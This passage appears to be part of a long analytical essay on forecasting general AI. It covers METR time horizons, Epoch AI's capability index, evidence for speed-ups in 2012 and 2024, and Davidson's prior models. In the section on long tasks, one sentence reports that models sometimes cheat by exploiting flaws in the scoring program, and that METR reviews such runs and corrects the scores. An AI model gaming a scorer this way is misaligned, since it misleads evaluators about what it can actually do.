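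METR runs each model several times on every task and fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. These are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

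In version 1.1 of the estimates, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Growth has been roughly exponential, so METR describes its speed by how long the horizon takes to double. A goal 16 times beyond the best model's horizon is four doublings away:

| Period | Doubling time | Time to meet a goal 16 times beyond the frontier |
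|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | about 26 months |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | about 17 months |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | about 12 months |

The gap is the same in every row, so the shorter waits come entirely from faster progress. But the estimate of the slow early pace depends on only three models from before 2023, which METR did not retest on its newer tasks. The doubling time from 2023 also depends on the choice of tasks. It was 165 days with an earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days with the 228 tasks of version 1.1, although the models were mostly the same.

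Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

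The best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, just when the trend seemed to steepen, so some of the apparent speed-up probably comes from the scale. But it can't all come from the scale, because the longest horizon in version 1.1 also grew quickly beyond the easy stretch. It went from 60 minutes to 320 between February and November 2025, doubling about every 113 days.

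### Running out of long tasks

METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. It estimated the times for the other 26, and thinks 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR treats any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

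Because there is so little data at the top of the range, small decisions have large effects on the estimates. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent horizons fell by up to 20%. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Models can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR searches for suspicious runs, has people review them and changes the scores where necessary.

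Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. This makes sense because an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would distort it. For instance, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

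On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is shorter than the one since 2019 but no shorter than version 1.1's figure for 2024 onwards. By this measure, progress stayed fast in 2026 but did not clearly speed up further.

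The models did worse when the work needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons may be much shorter in ordinary work as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google gave for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. METR's doubling times therefore best describe the speed of progress on tasks that a program can check.

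### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks. It uses the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' work to give each model a single capability score. When some models get middling scores on both an easier test and a harder one, Epoch AI can work out how much harder the second test is. Repeating this across about 40 benchmarks allows it to compare models that never took the same test. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

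Epoch AI looked for a change of speed in the record scores on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two straight lines that met at each one, and chose the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% range for the ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.3 to 3.1. The same method showed a break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, after which they grew 40% faster.

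Epoch AI links the change to *reasoning models*, which learn through trial and error to write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The 90% range for the date of the break ends in August, before these models came out. This is probably because the method fits two lines that have to meet, which can't show a sudden jump, so the best fit bends early to allow for one.

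A newer analysis by Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. September 2024 therefore seems a better date for the break than April.

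Scores in late 2026 were above even the faster line. Extending that line past June, when the last model in the fit came out, gives 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its 11 November newsletter, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 in September, nearly four points above the line but well within the range for that date.

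### One step or a steady rise?

A single step would mean progress switched to a faster constant speed in 2024. If progress is instead accelerating steadily, forecasts based on the speed since 2024 will already underestimate future progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added the next AI model to the data and repeated the process. It did this for its own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. Across the three, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

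Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test favours a step only slightly. A fourth measure, built from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, unlike in the tasks that companies have recently trained them on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

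It is hard to tell a step from a steady rise in the record scores, because moving the measurement date by less than four weeks changes the pattern. On 5 December the record was 126 in 2023, 137 in 2024, 153 in 2025 and 174 in 2026, with yearly gains that grew from 10 to 16 to 21 points. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 17 December 2024, and it scored 143. Measured from the end of each December, the gains were 16 points, 12 points and, with most of December 2026 left, 19 points so far.

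Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests another speed-up in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wide range for the estimate, about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that most of the continuing speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

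The same data may show another jump as well as a change of speed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic's public models sped up by a similar factor, 1.7, on Epoch AI's index. Their best score rose by about 14 points a year between October 2024 and November 2025, and by about 25 a year from then until Fable 5.2. Some of that speedup was Anthropic catching up with Google, which was three points ahead in November 2025.

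The record on the public index stayed close to the 14-point line until June 2026. If the whole field had doubled its speed in October 2025, the index should have shown it by early 2026, because two or three months of data were enough to detect a doubling reliably in Epoch AI's simulations. Either the speed-up was mostly Anthropic's, or it took months to reach models that the public could use.

In 2026, progress also outpaced a forecast for time horizons measured when a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model gets nearly everything right on many of the tests, but even the low end of its full range, 8 minutes, is above the predicted 7.

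A step in 2024 followed by constant speed described the public index well until mid-2026. It fits less well now, though a few high scores over three months can't establish a new trend.

### Training compute before and after 2010

METR's scale starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch AI's analysis starts in December 2021. For earlier decades, the best available series is *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a system. Some forecasters also use it to count attempts at general AI.

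Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with improvements in computer chips, and about every six months from then until 2022. Over ten years, compute would grow 64-fold at the older pace and about a millionfold at the newer one. If each doubling produces the same amount of progress, AI began to advance more than three times as fast around 2010.

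That assumption may be wrong. Better methods also raise capability, and Epoch AI estimates that in recent years they have cut the compute needed to reach a given level about sixfold each year. Compute figures can't show whether methods improved faster or slower before 2012. Progress may also have caused the growth in compute, if companies paid for larger training runs because deep learning had started to work. And training compute is a poor measure of what many older programs could do. Deep Blue's strength at chess, for example, came mainly from searching through positions during the game.

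More recent figures show how far compute and capability can diverge. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with METR's time horizons:

| Models compared | Time between them | Growth in training compute | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 68-fold | 23-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 3-fold | 61-fold |

Compute grew far less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than it had before, while the time horizon grew far more. The compute estimate for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of three, and Fithian's easy stretch inflates the 61-fold figure, but neither problem is large enough to explain the contrast. The compute figures alone would have suggested that progress slowed after GPT-4. So the change around 2010 shows that developers sharply increased one important input, but it is weaker evidence that machines became capable faster.

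### Comparing 2012, 2018 and 2024

The other popular candidate for a break is 2018, when researchers began to train language models on large amounts of general text before adapting them to particular tasks. This clearly helped with language tasks, including the New York science exam. It is harder to establish whether AI as a whole sped up then, because both capability scales start later.

Of the 13 goals set before 2012, 4 were met in the 52 goal-years from 2012 through 2017, and 3 in the 33 goal-years since the start of 2018.

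| Candidate date | Training compute | Old goals met per 100 goal-years | METR's time horizon | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning | doubling time fell from 20 months to 6 around 2010 | rose from 0.9 to 7.7 | no data | no data |
| 2018, pretrained language models | no break at that date | 7.7 before, 9.1 after | starts in 2019 | starts in 2021 |
| 2024, reasoning models | grew more slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | too few goals left | doubling time fell from about 197 days to 89 | rose from 6 to 14 points a year |

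The old goals are evidence of a large change in the pace of progress near 2012 and show almost none in 2018. But seven successes are too few to rule out a second change then, and only two of the seven goals, translation and Winograd schemas, depended on the kind of language ability that pretraining improved most. The old goals can't show whether the pace changed in 2024, because only three were still unmet by then.

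The evidence is strongest for two speed-ups, one in the early 2010s and one in 2024. No single scale covers both, so they may differ in size and kind. Progress may instead have accelerated smoothly over the whole period, which would look much the same to someone with data from only its start and end.

### One model, many goals

Counts of met goals exaggerate the evidence for any of these dates, because one general model can meet many goals at once. Epoch AI's index depends on a single number predicting a model's scores on 40 benchmarks reasonably well. If it does, a model with a much higher number will pass several benchmarks' thresholds together.

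Machines have met 11 of the 16 well-known goals posed since 2019. OpenAI's o3 met two of them, ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond, in the same month. GPT-6 Astra met two more, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Reasoning models met all of the 11 except MMLU. One could count this record as 11 successes, as nine model releases, or as the results of one new training method.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent results:

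n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose machines meet fifty benchmarks. If the results have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they count as about eight independent successes. That falls to about three at a correlation of 0.3 and only two at 0.5. A long list of beaten benchmarks can therefore give a misleadingly narrow margin of error, even if every result is correct.

The two capability scales share this weakness. METR and Epoch AI test many of the same models, and both use many software and mathematics tasks. Companies train reasoning models heavily on these subjects because a program can check the answers. The acceleration that both scales show in 2024 is therefore closer to one observation measured twice than to two separate confirmations.

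Successes on different AI goals have probably become more dependent on one another over time. Researchers had to build separate systems to beat the world's best Go players, transcribe telephone calls and predict the shapes of proteins, although all three systems used deep learning. Today one model can pass a science exam, repair software and solve grid puzzles, so ten successes in 2026 are weaker evidence about the speed of progress than ten in 2016 would have been.

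## Does the record imply a base rate that changes over time?

Machines met old AI goals about nine times as often after 2012 as before, and progress seems to have sped up again in 2024. A forecaster estimating a base rate for general AI must therefore decide whether the same yearly probability can apply to the whole period since the 1950s. The best-known model of this kind assumes a constant probability, though less strictly than it first appears.

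### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a *trial*, a unit that gets one chance of success, and assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance. Before the first trial, he took every value between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is then

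(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The result is the same as if there had been two imaginary trials at the start, one a success and one a failure.

Nobody has built general AI, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of failed years so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) counts 65 failed years between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting point for AI as a field, and the end of 2021. That gives 1/67, or 1.5%, for 2022. Forecasting from a year earlier, the end of 2020, Davidson calculates a 20% chance of general AI by the end of 2036.

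These figures look reasonable, but the rule that produces them was far too optimistic at the start. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so someone at Dartmouth who followed it would have put the probability of general AI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Counting each month as a trial instead of each year would raise the ten-year figure to 99%. Big research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and a forecast should not depend on whether people count in months or years.

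### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's 2021 report keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | What it controls | Davidson's basic choice |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, f | The chance of success in the first trial | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes, v | How firmly to hold that estimate as failures mount | 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 |
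| Trial definition | What gets one chance of success | A calendar year |

The imaginary trials explain how f and v work. Suppose there were v/f imaginary trials at the start and v of them succeeded, so the share of successes was f. After n real trials, all failures, the share of successes is

p = v / (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. With Davidson's values and 65 failed years, p is 1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, or about 0.27% for the next year. When v is 1, the yearly chances also combine into a simple formula for the next m years:

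m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

For the 15 years from 2022 to 2036, this is 15/379, or about 4%.

The first-trial probability, f, affects the forecast most. Davidson prefers values from 1/1000 to 1/100, which give a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of general AI by 2036. The number of virtual successes matters less within the range Davidson finds plausible, 0.5 to 1, but more extreme values have strange effects. If f is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but to 1/1100 with a tenth of one and only to 1/110 with ten. Moving the start date to 2000 raises the 2036 forecast from 4.2% to 4.8% when f is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 12% when f is 1/100.

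Davidson bases the range for f on four classes of past events, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. Davidson considers ambitious technology that a serious scientific field has set out to build the most relevant class. The 11 successes Davidson lists took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures. Davidson considers mathematical conjectures the least relevant class, and AI Impacts' data on them suggested a value of about 1/170. The hazard for conjectures appears to have jumped in 2026. The jump is evidence about how a hazard can change once people start working on a problem, but it is no reason to raise f, which describes how hard general AI should have looked before anyone tried to build it.

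A model with calendar-year trials cannot use that evidence. Its estimate for the next year was 1/300 at the start and 1/365 after 65 failures, and it will keep falling until general AI arrives, however many other goals machines meet first. Davidson intended this. The report is about what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built general AI. That person would not know how machines had done at chess, Go or the Riemann hypothesis.

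### Was there ever a first trial?

Under the model, general AI is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. Critics object that no meaningful first trial exists and that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however often they tried. By the late 19th century, electricity and better materials had made the bulb possible, and several inventors produced one. On this view, the hazard for an invention stays near zero until the necessary parts are available and then rises steeply. Thomas Edison's tests of thousands of filament materials look like a series of equal trials, but they covered only the last few years of a much longer effort.

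Davidson replies that the model need not be literally true. Any choice of f and v implies a set of probabilities for how much time general AI will take in total, and a forecaster can adopt those probabilities directly without believing in trials. When v is 1, the chance that success comes in trial n, as judged before any trials take place, is approximately

b / (b + n)², where b = 1/f − 1

This curve falls slowly and has a long tail, which suits someone who has little idea how hard the problem is. The size of a trial hardly matters as long as f changes to match. For example, counting in months with f at about 1/3600 gives the same 4% by 2036.

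Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. If the chance of success within the first 100 years is the same in both models, a model with ten steps gives general AI almost no chance at first, but its yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years. From then on, the two yearly chances differ by no more than a factor of about two, because the number of steps remaining is unknown and there may be only one.

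That is a good answer for the person in isolation, but a weaker one for a forecaster in 2026, who can see much of what machines still do badly. Knowing whether one step or ten remain could change the forecast by far more than a factor of two. Davidson accepts that the model leaves out evidence about how close general AI is and how fast it is approaching, which some people consider the most important evidence. The record of AI goals is evidence of this kind, and a model can include it by letting the hazard change.

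### Counting effort instead of years

One way to let the hazard change over time is to make it depend on how much effort goes into AI. Davidson's report includes two such models. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. In the other, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute spent on any single AI system. Both models keep the chance of success per trial constant, but the yearly hazard varies with the number of trials in that year.

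If an input grows from C₁ to C₂, the number of trials is

ln(C₂ / C₁) / ln 1.01

Davidson measures growth in research effort in percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort general AI needs. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years therefore counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more.

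To set the first-trial probability for researcher trials, Davidson starts from the calendar-year value and assumes that it suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research has grown faster, by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year has about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years from then to 2036 count as 40:

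40 / (300 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

The number of trials has risen by a factor of two and a half, but the forecast only doubles, because most of the extra trials are past failures.

For compute trials, Davidson combines several methods, and the forecast is higher again:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

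All figures are for general AI by 2036. The compute figure is the highest partly because of faster growth and partly because of a later start date. Half the weight in the central estimate goes to methods that count failures only from the point when developers could use about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Systems passed that point shortly before 2020, so these methods include few failures. Using the 1956 start date for every method lowers Davidson's estimate from 15% to 12%.

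Compute trials came quickly after Davidson's report. Its cautious path assumed that the largest system of 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about 200 times as much. Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in compute, so that growth covers about 70% of the trials on the cautious path, less than five years into a 16-year forecast, and about 36% of those on the aggressive path, in which spending on a single system reaches $100 billion.

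The record of goals allows a rough test of both effort models. Around 2010, the doubling time of training compute fell from about 20 months to six, which raised the number of trials from about 42 a year to 139. The compute model therefore predicts that the hazard slightly more than tripled. That is consistent with the count of old goals, which rose ninefold, with a 95% range of 2 to 53. The researcher model fits less well. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. Even if growth in the number of researchers had jumped from 11% a year to that rate, the number of trials would not quite have doubled.

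The compute model fits the speed-up of 2024 much less well. Compute grew by the equivalent of about 150 trials a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only about 46 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The model would therefore have predicted slower progress in a period when METR's and Epoch AI's scales both show it speeding up. The test is imperfect because Davidson's definition counts the largest system from any company, and other companies may have trained larger systems than OpenAI did. Still, the mismatch suggests that percentage growth in training compute only partly drives the hazard.

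### A step in the hazard

A simpler alternative is a hazard that jumps on a certain date and stays at the new level. Ten years at Davidson's 1/365 give a total chance of

1 − (364/365)¹⁰ ≈ 2.7%

If the hazard is ten times as high, the chance is

1 − (355/365)¹⁰ ≈ 24%

A corrected forecast of 24% would be too high, even though the tenfold jump behind it is close to the ninefold rise in the count of old goals. The 1/365 figure treats every failed year since 1956 as equally weak evidence. If the hazard jumped in 2012, each year since then offered a much better chance of building general AI, so each failure in those years should lower the forecast more than an earlier one.

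Suppose that every year from 2012 on is worth ten earlier years. The 55 years from 1957 to 2011 count as 55 trials, and the 15 years from 2012 to 2026 count as 150, for a total of 205 failures. The next ten years contain another 100 trials. With f at 1/300, the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is

100 / (300 + 205 + 99) ≈ 17%

The adjustment makes more difference to people who start out more optimistic:

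| First-trial probability | Constant hazard | Current hazard simply multiplied by ten | Tenfold step in 2012, with past failures recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 9% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 24% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 45% | 25% |

These are chances of general AI between 2027 and 2036. With a starting value of 1/1000, fifteen years without general AI after the step are unsurprising, and recounting them changes the result little. With a starting value of 1/100, a tenfold step raises the chance to about 10% a year at first, so fifteen years without general AI are strong evidence that the problem is harder than that. Even Laplace's starting value of 1/2 would give only a 33% chance over the same period.

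The date of the step matters for the same reason. A recent speed-up supports a higher forecast than an older one of the same size, because there have been fewer years of failure at the higher rate. If the tenfold jump came in 2024 instead, there are only three such years, and the forecast rises from 17% to 20% with f at 1/300 and from 33% to 51% with f at 1/2.

A forecaster can combine the constant-hazard model with the model that has a step in 2012. Davidson gives several models an initial weight and then reduces the weight of those that gave a higher chance of general AI having arrived already. With f at 1/300, the chance that nobody would build general AI by the end of 2026 was 81% under the constant model and 59% under the step model. If the two started with equal weight, the constant model now has 58% and the step model 42%. Their combined forecast is about an 8.5% chance that general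 AI is built in the next ten years, compared with 9.6% if the weights had stayed equal.

Those weights depend only on the absence of general AI. The rise in the count of other goals is separate evidence for a step, and would shift weight towards the step model if general AI behaves like those goals.

Davidson's central forecast also falls with each year that passes without general AI. It gives an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, with extremes of 1% and 18%, after combining the three kinds of trial and allowing a 10% chance that general AI is impossible. Davidson calculated that ruling out general AI before the end of 2025 would cut the 8% to 4.6%. That date has now passed. Losing five of the 16 years would by itself lower the forecast to about 5.5%, and the rest of the fall probably comes mostly from failures counting as evidence against the more optimistic models.

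So someone who uses Davidson's model exactly as written should be less optimistic in late 2026 than in 2021, despite AI's progress since then. This is the clearest sign that the model leaves out something important. But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of applying a higher hazard to future years without also applying it to recent ones.

### Do all hazards rise together?

A rise in the hazard for chess, translation or mathematics affects the forecast for general AI only if the hazards share a cause. They probably do, because faster chips, larger training runs, better methods and more researchers help with many tasks at once, which is why one new model can now meet several goals together. If something has multiplied the hazards for all these goals by ten, it has probably raised the hazard for general AI too.

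Even if the hazard (the chance that an unmet goal is met in a given year) has risen, it may not have risen by the same factor for every goal. The hazard may also differ by kind of goal, and the record contains more of some kinds than others. For example, if goals whose results a computer can check had a hazard of 40% and open-ended goals had a hazard of 5%, a list with four of the first kind for every one of the second would have an average hazard of 33%. At that average, a goal would have a 98% chance of being met within ten years. But general AI has to do the open-ended work too, and a goal with a 5% hazard has only a 40% chance of being met in that time.

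Real hazards seem to differ in this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human institutions will limit the speed of its effects. They test the limits of AI agents by giving them long, messy tasks. In one test, agents had to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

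AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly reports that AI already matches human experts in some areas where results are easy to check. It lists hard-to-verify tasks among the limitations that AI must overcome before it can reliably automate most mental work. Epoch AI's test on its own work fits the same pattern.

The companies' focus on training with answers that a program can check would explain the difference, and it also makes recent goals a biased sample. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to check, so the large jump in the hazard for conjectures may be close to the largest in any field. Older goals are biased in the same way, though less so, because somebody had to be able to tell that a machine had won at chess or transcribed a conversation correctly.

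The record also omits goals that nobody has written down. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that current benchmarks lean heavily towards abilities that AI has already mastered. They list several abilities that tests mostly leave out, including learning throughout life, remembering particular events, and judging one's own thinking. If general AI needs these abilities, a high hazard on existing benchmarks is weak evidence about when machines will acquire them.

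None of this proves that the hazard for open-ended goals is low or failing to rise. A decision to accept or reject a paper doesn't show how close it came, so machines could improve a great deal before any paper passes. In Epoch AI's test, the best average score rose sharply within a month, although the number of tasks completed stayed at zero. An early lack of successes could therefore reflect either slow progress or fast progress that has not yet reached the threshold.

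Machines have met few robotics goals in any period, but this is less of an obstacle to general AI than it might seem. Davidson's definition covers only mental work, so a machine could qualify even if it could not fold laundry.

### When many goals must be met together

General AI resembles a set of goals, all of which machines must meet. Suppose five goals remain, and each unmet goal has a 20% chance of being met each year. Each goal then has an 89.3% chance of being met within ten years. If the goals are independent, the chance that machines meet all five in that time is 0.893⁵, or about 57%. With ten remaining goals, it is about 32%.

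The hazard for a combination of goals can also change when the hazard for each goal is constant. If each of five goals has a 20% chance of being met each year until it is met, the chance that machines meet all five in the first year is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they have not met all five after nine years, they have probably met most of them, and the chance of finishing in the tenth year is about 16%. The hazard for general AI can therefore rise from near zero to a high level even if the hazard for each part of the problem stays constant. Critics of constant trials describe this pattern, which would not appear in a count of met goals until very late.

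Having many goals left to meet lowers the forecast but also makes it more sensitive to a speed-up that affects all of them. With hazards of 2% a year instead of 20%, each of the five goals has an 18% chance of being met in ten years, and the chance of meeting them all is about one in 5,000. A tenfold rise in every hazard therefore raises the chance of meeting all five from 0.02% to 57%, a far larger proportional change than the same rise produces for a single goal. A forecaster who expects many independent obstacles should start with a very low forecast but raise it sharply if all the hazards have risen together.

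In Davidson's calculations, the chance of general AI by 2036 depends heavily on what the forecaster knows about the remaining goals. If general AI requires meeting several independent goals, and the forecaster knows only that at least one is unmet, the chance rises slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% for two goals. It rises because Davidson keeps the chance of success in the first century the same, so requiring several goals shifts that chance from early years to later ones. If the forecaster instead knows that several goals remain and that researchers have failed at each of them since 1956, the chance falls sharply. Using Laplace's starting value for each goal, it is 20% with one remaining goal, 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

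Those low figures depend on treating the goals as independent, which Davidson calls an aggressive assumption. A method that helps with most mental tasks will probably help with the rest, so meeting some goals is evidence that others are within reach. If the goals were independent, meeting 997 out of 1,000 would not make the last three any more likely to be met. If the five goals in the earlier example were instead perfectly correlated, the chance of meeting all of them in ten years would be 89%, the same as for one. The actual chance in that example is probably between 57% and 89%, but no one knows how many separate goals general AI requires or what their hazards are.

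### If compute growth slows

The models disagree most about what would happen if training compute stopped growing so quickly. Suppose that its doubling time went from six months back to 20:

| Model | Effect on the yearly hazard |
|---|---|
| Constant chance per calendar year | None |
| Step in 2012 or 2024 | None, unless rapid compute growth was sustaining the higher level |
| Constant chance per researcher trial | None, if the number of researchers keeps growing as before |
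| Constant chance per compute trial | Falls by about 70% |
| Different hazards for different kinds of goal | Falls most for goals that depend on larger training runs |

The compute model's hazard would fall to zero if compute stopped growing, which is too extreme because developers could still find better ways to use the compute they had. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold saving in compute each year from better methods, equivalent to about 2.6 doublings of compute. Growth in compute itself adds two doublings a year at the fast pace and 0.6 at the slow one. If a trial counted both kinds of gain, the slowdown would cut the hazard by about 30% instead of 70%. The cut might be larger than 30%, since researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

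A halt in hiring would lower the hazard more gradually. After a long period of 11% annual growth, the total effort to date equals roughly ten years of work at the current level. If the number of researchers then stayed the same, the total would still grow by about 10% in the first year, but only about 5% a year after a decade. The number of researcher trials, and the hazard with it, would therefore halve in about ten years.

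Davidson's long-range forecast already includes a slowdown. It assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and about 4% a year after that, and that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2036 and then stays there. The forecast chance of general AI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so the average gain falls from about half a percentage point a year to a fifth of a point. That drop is due partly to accumulated failures and partly to fewer trials per year.
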